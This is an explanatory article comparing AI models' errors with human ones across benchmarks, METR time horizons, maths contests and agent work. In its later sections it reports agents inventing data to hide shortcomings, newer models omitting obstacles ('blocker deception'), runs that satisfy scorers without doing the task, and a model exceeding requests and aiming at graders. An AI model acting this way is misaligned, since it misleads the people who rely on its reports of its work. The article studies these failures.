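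However, of the six biases that Kraishan tested, only anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, clearly ran in the human direction. In framing tests, people tend to avoid risk when a choice is described in terms of gains and accept it when the same choice is described in terms of losses, but these models shifted the opposite way. This reversal fits the definition of an alien error, and someone who looked only for the human bias would miss it. Loss aversion was also reversed on average, but this may not be an error, because a decision-maker who cared only about average winnings would show the same pattern.

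The experiment has limitations. It used only five decisions for each bias, so only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. The models also reasoned fairly briefly, however high Kraishan set the limit. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens on average, and even the highest averages for a single decision were around 3,400.

Reasoning can also improve results without removing a bias. In another of Wason's experiments, people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover a hidden rule by proposing other sets of three. They tend to propose sets that fit their current guess, which makes a wrong guess hard to detect. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the task for eleven models. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games, up from 33%. But for every 100 proposals that fitted its guess, it made only 14 that didn't, down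 from 50 without reasoning.

Models that tried more often to disprove their own guesses found the rule more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most successful, at 73%, and made 66 attempts to disprove its guess for every 100 tests that fitted it. The bias persists in models that reason, but instructions developed to help people overcome it also helped models, raising their average success rate from 42% to 56% in Jhaveri and colleagues' tests.

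### Sentences that mislead readers

A garden-path sentence leads readers to misread its grammar at first. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell", then have to reread the sentence as "The horse that someone raced past the barn fell". They slow down sharply at "fell". Language models also assign the word a low probability, but *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) cites earlier work in which those probabilities accounted for only a tenth to a thirtieth of the readers' delay.

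*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) measured understanding directly by asking people and 31 models a simple question after each test sentence. The sentences covered four kinds of garden-path sentence and three other difficult structures, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." People averaged only 28% correct across the seven structures.

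For larger models, the order of difficulty of the seven structures was generally closer to the human order. OpenAI's o4-mini matched it best, with a rank correlation of 0.93, although each correlation was calculated from only seven averages. The main exception was garden-path sentences, which were harder relative to the other structures for models than for people. GPT-5, on a low reasoning setting, got 47% of the garden-path questions right and 94% of the others, compared with 26% and 32% for people.

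Some of the questions may not measure misreading. Volunteers read "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and were asked whether the man hunted the deer. The expected answer is no, since the sentence doesn't say what he hunted, and only 13% of people gave it. But only 19% gave it after "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no grammatical trap. Most people seem to have made a reasonable guess about what the man was hunting. The volunteers also saw the sentences one word at a time, two per second, and had five seconds to answer. Someone who could reread the sentence would probably do better.

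Amouyal and colleagues also compared each difficult sentence with a plainer version. People and mid-strength models did worse on the difficult one. The weakest models did badly on both versions, and the strongest often did equally well on both. On these tasks, the human pattern emerges as models improve and can disappear when they become good enough. More reasoning can also reduce the pattern. On a high reasoning setting, GPT-5's accuracy on garden-path sentences rose to almost 90%, which closed most of the gap with its accuracy on other structures.

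## Tests made only of tasks people find easy

Problems that mislead people can show whether models share human mistakes, but they reveal little about mistakes that people would rarely make. To find those, researchers have written tests in which nearly every question is easy for people. The coffee mug and neon sign questions come from one such test, Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

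The exam's 544 questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The questions in 79 of the families come with pictures, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). The mug question is from a family on counting objects. The neon sign question is from one on identifying colours, and its answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. The text questions include simple sums and instructions that forbid the most natural way of answering.

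### Sixteen answers in a row

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but averaged 85.8% on the exam's main measure, the share of question families that a model gets entirely right. To get a family right, a model must answer all four of its questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

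How to interpret the score depends on how many answers it covers. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get all four answers right 88.5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 4) but all 16 right only 61% of the time. A score of 85.8% over four answers would therefore suggest that errors were scattered almost at random, but over 16 answers it is far higher than independent errors would produce. The failures therefore cluster in a minority of families, and the leading models get most families right every time.

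The errors made by GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, cluster strongly. Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and got 92.4% of families entirely right, compared with 70% if its errors had been independent. It averaged 0.35 errors per family of 16 answers, but only 7.6% of families contained any errors. Those families therefore averaged about 4.6 errors each (0.352 / 0.076), compared with about 1.2 if errors had been independent.

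A model could produce a set with four or five errors by failing one of the questions on every attempt, or by failing each of them about once in four attempts. Asking the same question again would reveal the second pattern but not the first, while trying a variation could reveal either. The five leading models solved every family at least once, which suggests that they have the necessary skills but use them inconsistently.

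Even in Astra's bad sets, about 11 of the 16 answers were right, so one correct answer is weak evidence that a model can be trusted with that kind of question. Several trials are a much better test. If a model fails on a kind of question 29% of the time, five trials have an 82% chance of producing at least one error.

Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could still fail most tasks that consist of many steps. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would fail most tasks of 23 or more steps. But the errors cluster, so the risk depends heavily on what the steps are. The model might complete a long task nearly every time if it always gets that kind of step right, but often fail a much shorter one that relies on counting objects in pictures.

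### How easy the questions are for people

Four people independently checked the seeds, and a seed stayed in the exam only if at least three of them answered it correctly. Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The models' single-attempt scores, which are the fair comparison, were 96% to 98%. Astra, the best model, was wrong about 2% of the time and the human raters about 9%, even though the questions were chosen because people find them easy.

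The 85.8% for whole families reflects a much stricter standard, which people might not meet either. A person who was right 90.8% of the time and made errors independently would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster too, so the true figure could be much higher, but we can't tell how much higher from the raters' single attempts.

Checking the seeds with people helps rule out faulty answer keys, because at least three of the four raters had to agree with the key. However, it doesn't ensure that almost everyone finds a question easy. A question that a quarter of people get wrong would still pass about 74% of the time.

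Kelly and colleagues also set out to compare the models' errors with human difficulty, but the exam's design makes any such comparison hard to interpret. The check removes seeds that two or more of the four raters missed, so the remaining seeds vary little in measured difficulty. The correlation could therefore be weak even if models struggled most with the questions that people find slightly harder.

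### How the choice of questions affects the result

The raters' check selects questions that people can answer, and Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that models get wrong. They worked out categories from social media posts of models' elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions. In May and June 2026 they asked each of five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, every candidate seed question four times. They kept a seed only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong.

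This selection rule can greatly exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions. Suppose there are 10,000 easy questions. Models never miss 9,000 of them and miss each of the other 1,000 on 5% of attempts, so the true error rate is 0.5%. The rule would reject all of the first group and keep about 640 of the second. The resulting test would show an error rate of 5%, ten times the true rate.

Reviewers also had to agree that failure on the question would look "logically absurd" for such a capable model. They would therefore have left out questions that models miss through understandable slips, even if most errors on easy questions were of that kind. As a result, the exam can't show what share of a model's ordinary errors are absurd.

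The test also cannot show what share of a model's errors fall on easy cases, because it contains no hard ones. It does show that models make errors people would not expect, including models such as Astra that are newer than those used to select the questions.

A similar selection effect occurs with very hard questions. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the test's makers tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. When the test came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. The difference between a model's error rates on the First and Last Exams would therefore largely reflect how the questions were selected, rather than whether the model fails more on easy or hard ones. A fair estimate would need an audit of errors on ordinary cases, like the one Google researchers did for ImageNet photographs.

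### Errors in seeing

Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers on the First Exam. Misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounting objects another 23%. Only 58% of the exam's questions have pictures, so models were about twice as likely to get a picture question wrong as a text question. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols.

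Models do much worse than people on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test from the companies Scale AI and Elorian of what people infer from a scene at a glance. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used 522 questions about photographs and video clips. One question is whether a vehicle can fit between two parked cars, and another is why someone has stopped running after a bus. Twenty people got 93.1% right. The best of the 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, and most scored below 40%. In October, Scale Labs listed a newer entry, Gemini 4 Argon, at 55.4%, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra is well within the margin of error.

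Guo and colleagues used different selection rules for this test. They discarded questions that needed expert knowledge or that people could reasonably interpret in different ways, and kept only those that passed three rounds of human review. About 15% of the 3,466 original questions remained. This process favours questions that people agree on, which partly explains the high human score. But none of the test's three design principles requires models to fail, so the low model scores are harder to attribute to selection.

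Questions about a person's feelings or intentions have no independently known answer, and Guo and colleagues caution that they measure agreement with the people who wrote and reviewed the test. The 25 models averaged 24.4% on questions about social situations and 34.1% on the rest. Differences in interpretation could explain part of that gap, although the 20 people who took the test got 89.1% of the social questions right.

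A model that fails nearly half the time here has an incomplete skill, whereas the leading models' failures on the First Exam are residual errors. The Sixth Sense results are more useful for showing that different models fail for similar reasons. On questions that five or more models got wrong, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason, such as overlooking a decisive clue or misjudging whether something would fit. A second model may therefore be a poor check on the first, even if it comes from another company.

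Reading an analogue clock is a narrower skill with a similar gap. When Alek Safar released ClockBench in 2025, the best of 11 models got 13.3% of the questions right, compared with 89.1% for five people, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. People made some mistakes because the clocks had unusual designs. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that the best score had risen to 50.6%. Another model, Gemini Deep Think, had already reached the gold medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

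More reasoning doesn't reliably help with clocks either. On a leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, one Qwen model scored 39.4%, but the version trained to think before answering scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting scored 11.1%. The versions differ in more than the amount of reasoning, so these comparisons don't isolate its effect. Guo and colleagues varied the reasoning setting within the same model and found modest overall gains, with some drops. As the setting increased, Astra's accuracy at working out what had happened before a scene went from 48% to 64%, then to 50%, then to 56%.

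Software that lets a model work through a question in many steps, for example by zooming in on parts of a picture, helped more. It raised Claude Opus 5's score on 388 of the Sixth Sense questions from 30.8% to 51.3%. Across the four combinations of model and software that Guo and colleagues tested, failures fell from 944 to 759. However, depth mistakes, in which the model wrongly takes objects that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space, only fell from 102 to 101. Zooming in on a flat picture doesn't recover the missing depth, though people can usually judge it from the same picture.

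### Whether easy failures disappear together

As models improve, they might fail less often on easy tasks in general, or companies might fix these failures one at a time after someone points them out. The difference matters to anyone checking AI work, because better scores on known weaknesses suggest that there are fewer unknown ones if the improvement is broad, but are little evidence of that if companies only fix particular failures.

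SimpleBench, a test from 2024, has one of the longer records of results. It has 213 multiple-choice questions, each with six options, on everyday subjects such as physical common sense, time and social situations. According to Epoch AI, its makers wanted questions that were relatively easy for people but challenging for the models of the time. In the first version of the results, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% and nine people averaged 83.7%. In November 2025, SimpleBench listed Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%. Mikhail Doroshenko recorded in a newsletter on benchmark results that Claude Fable took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.6%. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6%, according to Tabbit (2026), a website that summarises such results.

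The best model's error rate had therefore fallen from 58% to 13% in about two years. Claude Fable 5.1 beat the human average but not the best person, who scored 95.4%. The human average is imprecise because it comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions. Still, Guo and colleagues made an out-of-date claim in October 2026 when they cited SimpleBench as evidence that leading models lag significantly behind people.

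The rise on SimpleBench fits either explanation. Companies have known about this kind of trick question for two years and could have trained their models on similar ones. The Sixth Sense results are a better test because the questions were new, so companies could hardly have trained on them. The table, calculated from scores that Guo and colleagues report, shows how many percentage points each newer model gained or lost against its predecessor.

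| Older and newer model | All questions | Time and causes | Physical and spatial | Social | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | +1.2 | −0.5 | +2.3 | −4.9 | +8.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | +15.4 | +17.1 | +17.2 | +14.0 | +11.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | +7.0 | +4.2 | +8.5 | +8.2 | +6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | +14.1 | +12.7 | +9.9 | +12.4 | +25.5 |
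| Muse Spark 1.2 to 1.3 | +12.9 | +16.0 | +13.9 | +4.6 | +16.1 |

Whenever a new version improved substantially, it improved in all four areas. That would be surprising if companies were only fixing particular failures, and it suggests that an ability used in all four areas, perhaps vision, had improved. But GPT-6 Luna was no better than its predecessor, and GPT-6 Sol was hardly better. Each overall score has a margin of error of three to four points, so small changes could be chance.

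A model that is better overall can still be weak at particular tasks. Astra had the best overall score of the models in the paper, but at its highest reasoning setting it scored only 22% on questions about whether someone could reach an object or a place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% on the same questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52%. There seem to be only about 27 of these questions, so the figures are rough. A company that switched from Claude Opus 5.5 to Astra for its higher overall score might get fewer errors in total but many more of this kind.

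Progress on easy tasks also seems to be keeping up with progress on expert ones. Stanford HAI reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a year. The best score on ClockBench rose by 37 points between the test's release and the 2026 AI Index. Scores on both tests started very low and had plenty of room to rise, so the similar gains don't show that errors on easy and hard tasks fall at the same rate in ordinary use.

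The First Exam also offers some evidence of broad improvement. Every seed had drawn a wrong answer from at least one model in May or June, but by November Astra was getting 97.8% of the exam's answers right. Some of the apparent improvement may be chance, since a seed could qualify with a single wrong answer out of 20, possibly from a much weaker model. Google is now offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find more everyday questions that current models get wrong. If companies are mainly fixing known failures rather than improving their models broadly, scores should rise faster on the 112 exam questions Google has published than on the 432 it has kept private.

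## Long tasks, mathematical proofs and deployed agents

The tests described so far mostly consist of short questions. Many people now give models work that would take a person hours, such as repairing a program or analysing a dataset. An agent is a model that does such work in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. If agents fail at what people find difficult, they should rarely fail at jobs that take a skilled person minutes, and fail more often at jobs that take the person longer.

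### Measuring tasks in human time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains the best-known measurements of this. METR, a research non-profit, pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks while it times them. These professionals average about five years of relevant experience. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and software scores the results.

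For each agent, METR fits a curve of the same shape as the one in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time taking the place of difficulty:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂(human time)))

Here a is the agent's ability, and b is how quickly its chance of success falls each time the time a task takes a person doubles. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours. The agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

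In *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted that GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve, with b at about 0.56, so the model's failure rate at other task lengths can be calculated from them.

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's chance of failure on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
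| 30 seconds | 1% |
| 5 minutes | 6% |
| 25 minutes | 20% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 12 hours | 79% |

On these tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts whether models fail. But short tasks still account for many of the failures if there are enough of them. If an office gave GPT-5 ten five-minute tasks for every task of 2 hours 17 minutes, it would see an average of 0.63 failures on the ten short tasks and 0.5 on the long one.

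The figures for 2026 are much higher but much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) introduced take people eight hours or more, and the newest models fail relatively few tasks overall. The estimates have also become sensitive to details of the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

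The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, often because too few people had succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of progress was much less sensitive to such assumptions than the horizons were. The uncertainty makes it harder to tell whether the strongest agents fail where humans struggle, because the few tasks they still fail include many of those with the least reliable human times.

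### Tasks of equal length that are not equally hard

A smooth curve of success rate against task length can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance on every attempt, only about 3% of the tasks would have ended the same way all six times, so something other than length decides most of these outcomes.

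Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI models. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The standard curve predicts about 60% if attempts are independent. Failure on a long task is therefore often systematic, in that trying again doesn't help. This doesn't show that the agent makes the same mistake each time. It could fail in a different way on each attempt, and comparing the results would then reveal that they disagree.

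Nguyen and Fithian also allowed a more flexible relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was on average barely harder for the models than a three-minute one. The true gap between the five-minute and 25-minute rows of the table is therefore probably smaller than the fitted curve suggests.

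Over the whole suite, human time predicts difficulty well. Nguyen and Fithian's standard for a good predictor is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.71, compared with 0.13 to 0.42 for the exam and word-puzzle results based on people's measured performance. The comparison favors human time, though, because METR's tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, and a correlation is usually higher when the items differ more. Exam questions differ less, more like the METR tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. Within that range, human time does little to predict which tasks a model will fail.

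A task suite may also leave out the tasks on which people and machines differ most. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics as examples of tasks that are quick for people but hard for AI, and notes that other tasks would take people an extremely long time but AI very little. METR's suite consists mainly of software work that a program can score. Adding many picture puzzles like those in the previous section would weaken the correlation even if the models stayed the same.

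### Long tasks and hard tasks

The time a person needs for a task depends on its length as well as its difficulty. A job can take five hours because it needs a rare insight or because it consists of 30 ordinary ten-minute steps. An agent that gets each of those steps right 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, would complete the job only 21% of the time, even though no step is harder than any other. METR excludes work that people could easily split up, such as a thousand separate mathematics problems, but this doesn't remove the effect, because the chance of a mistake also grows with each step of a coherent job.

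A half-life model can help check how much task length alone could explain. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, its success rate would halve at regular intervals, and its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, that would be 44 minutes, but the actual figure was 25 minutes, so it failed more often on shorter tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. Given its 50% horizon, a constant rate would mean failing 12% of 25-minute tasks, compared with 20% on the fitted curve. Some short tasks may be much harder for the model than their length suggests, which would fit the scatter around the curve.

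The length of a task also makes failures harder to interpret. An agent that fails at a five-hour job has failed at something people find demanding, but its mistake might be a subtle design flaw that many engineers would also have introduced, or a wrong file name in the second minute. Time-horizon charts cover whole jobs, so a reviewer can't conclude from them that agents fail on the hard parts.

### Software, video and judgment

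Outside software, the link between how long a task takes humans and whether AI fails at it is often weaker. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time correlated only weakly with AI success on tasks that required understanding video, and a separate study's finding that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects a single model's horizons on different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

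On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update included much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are also difficult for people, so it isn't obvious that these failures would surprise them. The first result is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests designed by people the staff would have considered useful.

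Such differences appear within a single company's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own AI research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. An engineer would probably also find the coding harder, so the gap could roughly match what humans find difficult.

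Overall, the agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. On METR's suite, a model from early 2026 had already reached a 50% success rate on tasks of about 12 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. The time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's.

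Part of this difference comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Another part may come from how human time is measured. METR's professionals start with little knowledge of the project, so they take longer than someone who already works on it. If a job takes a newcomer four hours and an experienced employee one, an agent that can just manage it has a four-hour horizon when measured against the newcomer and a one-hour horizon when measured against the employee. Naam's ratios could therefore exaggerate how much worse agents are at real work.

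### Mathematics, from contests to research

Problems are better ranked by human difficulty in mathematics than in most other work, because thousands of people have attempted contest problems under the same conditions. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, systems from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42. The programmer Simon Willison noted that both solved problems 1 to 5 but failed problem 6, which is meant to be the hardest. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that five contestants had perfect scores, so at least five of them solved problem 6.

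A year later, that last failure was gone. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 100% on the 2026 problems. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

Errors should disappear in this order if models fail where people struggle, but the evidence is thin. A system that missed one problem at random would have a one-in-six chance of missing the sixth, and two systems trained on similar material provide less evidence than two independent ones. Contests of this kind can no longer show where the best models fail, because a perfect score leaves no errors to study.

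The First Proof results suggest that a problem's distance from the existing literature may be a more useful guide than its difficulty for a mathematician deciding which AI-generated proofs to distrust.

OpenAI initially trusted its failed proof for problem 2 of First Proof, so the error can't have been easy to see. But experts can overlook errors they wouldn't make themselves. A long proof could contain a step that no trained mathematician would write, which readers miss because so much of the surrounding argument is correct and difficult, or it could contain the kind of gap that referees find in human papers every year. Marking each proof right or wrong can't distinguish these cases. Someone would have to find the first false step in each failed proof, classify the mistake, and compare the results with errors in proofs by people of similar ability.

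Software can now do part of the checking. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a specialised language, a program can verify every step and will reject any false one, whether or not a person would have spotted it. The program can't verify that the formal statement means what its author intended. For instance, a definition might treat zero as a positive number. A mathematician could notice this within minutes, but only by reading the definitions, which are the easiest part of the work to skip. Far more people will read them for a famous conjecture than for a routine lemma.

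### How agents fail at work

It is hard to tell what went wrong from a score on a whole task, so some researchers have compared how agents and people do the same job. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares the two in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers built software that turns a record of computer activity into a sequence of understandable steps, then applied it to human workers and agents.

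The agents took steps that partly matched those of people, but solved almost everything by writing code, even in design, where people usually work on screen and look at what they are making. The agents' work was of lower quality than people's, and they often hid its shortcomings by inventing data or misusing advanced tools.

The preference for code may explain some alien errors. Someone who lays out a poster by hand sees at once that a heading covers a photograph. An agent that places both by their coordinates may never look at the finished poster, so it can easily make this mistake even though it would be obvious there.

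Invented data is more troublesome for a reviewer because an invented number looks like any other. People sometimes make up figures too, but a clerk who can't read an invoice would normally be expected to ask about it or leave the entry blank. The researchers studied agents from 2025, so their results can't show how often agents in late 2026 invent data.

A related problem appears in newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, compares the two models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions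 in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce it.

This failure has little to do with the difficulty of the task, since noticing a missing file and mentioning it are both easy. GPT-6.2 Astra also did best on Humanity's First Exam, so a model can improve on easy questions while getting worse at an easy part of a job. Two tests are too few to establish a trend. Employees also have reasons to keep quiet about problems, and without giving them the same tests, nobody can tell whether models leave out obstacles more often than people do. For someone who relies on the report, though, the omission matters more than its cause, because without being told about the missing file they may not know where to look.

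Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in a newsletter, describes a broader version of the same contrast in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). He argues that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. It tends to do more than users asked for, and it seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgment, informed by mostly negative user reactions, which may overrepresent people with complaints.

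More systematic evidence also shows that high scores don't guarantee acceptable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its overall capabilities index. Work can fall short because one part was hard or because several parts were done carelessly, so the result doesn't favour either view of where errors fall.

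### Errors that nobody recorded

Every source in this section counts only errors that a person or program detected. A scoring program detects only the errors its author thought to test for. METR uses automatic searches and then several human reviewers to find runs in which an agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the task, but it counts any such run they miss as a success. Companies usually treat work that nobody questions as finished.

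The errors that reviewers miss are unlikely to be a random sample of all errors. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 50 in steps that reviewers consider hard and 50 in steps they consider easy. If reviewers check the hard steps closely and catch 80% of the errors there, but only 20% of those in the easy steps, they will record 40 errors in hard steps and 10 in easy ones. The record would suggest that four-fifths of the agent's errors occur where people expect them, when the true share is half.

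The opposite bias is also possible. Anyone who looks at a simple table can see a wrong total, but a flawed statistical assumption may go unnoticed because few readers could recognise it. Which effect is larger depends on how people check the work. A company could find out by having experts redo a random sample of accepted work, including the easy steps. This would be expensive because most of the steps would contain no mistake.

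## Why errors might become more or less like human ones

An audit of accepted work could show where a model's errors fall today, but companies replace their models every few months. Whether the next model will fail in the same places depends on what causes the errors. Researchers have proposed several causes. As models get stronger, some of these should make the remaining errors more like human ones, and others should make them less so. Several causes could affect the same model, so it helps to know what pattern of errors to expect from each and how to test for it.

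### Ambiguous cases and copied mistakes

Some cases don't contain enough information for anyone to answer reliably. A blurred photograph might fit two breeds of dog equally well, and a contract might support two readings. Suppose that ten cases in 1,000 are ambiguous in this way, and that people and models each get about half of them wrong. A model that makes 100 errors on the 1,000 cases will make about five of them on the ambiguous ones. A successor that makes only ten errors will still make about five there, so the share of errors that come from ambiguous cases will rise from 5% to 50%.

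If ambiguity is the main cause, the remaining errors should fall on cases where experts disagree. Extra information, such as a sharper photograph, should help both people and models, but more training should not. But ambiguity doesn't seem to explain every error. In Vasudevan and colleagues' audit of ImageNet photographs, the reviewers set aside the debatable cases and still found that about two in five of the real mistakes were obvious.

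Language models may also copy mistakes from the text they learn from. A model that predicted human writing perfectly would also predict its errors. If 30% of the people who write about a question get it wrong in the same way, the model would give that wrong answer a probability of about 30%. As models get better at predicting text, their wrong answers should increasingly match the most common human ones.

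Companies also train models to give correct answers, which should weaken this effect wherever a computer can check the answer. Researchers could test the explanation by giving the same questions to a model before and after that training. The fallacy experiments fit the prediction, but they compared finished models from different companies, so they can't show that copying is the cause.

### Different inputs

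Software cuts text into tokens before a language model receives it, so the model may get a whole word as one unit and has to learn separately how to spell it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) lists this among eleven characteristic weaknesses, along with the lack of a body. One task in the paper is to replace each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard. A person can look at the keyboard, but a text-only model has to work out the layout from what people have written about it.

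If different inputs explain models' errors, even very capable models should make errors unlike human ones on anything that people perceive directly and models don't. One way to test this is to check whether a model has the information its inputs seem to leave out. For the journal version of *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave their models a spelling test and found that they could reliably spell their tokens. Tokens alone therefore don't explain why the same models failed at tasks that involve rearranging letters. Different inputs are a more promising explanation for errors with pictures, which made up most of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam.

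### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

Models also learn from different examples than people do. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows the effect this can have in the 15 puzzle, a case small enough to explain fully. The player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one gap until the numbers are in order.

Bhatia invented a small language for writing down solutions. Its 17 symbols stand for the 15 tiles, the gap and a full stop. A sentence describes the starting board in its first 16 symbols, then lists the tiles to move in order, and ends with a full stop when the puzzle is solved. Bhatia then chose a million starting boards at random, had a program solve them, and, using only these solutions, trained a small network of the type used in ChatGPT to predict the next symbol.

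The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards. It made the same moves as the program on 2,996 of them and found a different route on the other two. It could not have done this by memorising solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia next gave the model a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce a full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

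This is because a random board is almost never close to solved. Most need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 or fewer, so a million random boards would probably contain none that easy. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect at difficulty levels where it had plenty of examples, but fell sharply on easier boards.

The model's training included many nearly solved boards, since every solution passes through one just before the end. But these boards almost certainly always appeared after a long series of moves, never written out as the starting board. A person would recognise the two as the same situation. The model's failure therefore depended on how the problem was presented as well as on the problem itself.

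Testing on random boards would hardly ever reveal this weakness. If one board in 100 in actual use were already solved or one move from solved, and the model failed on all of those, about 94% of its errors would be on boards that a child could solve.

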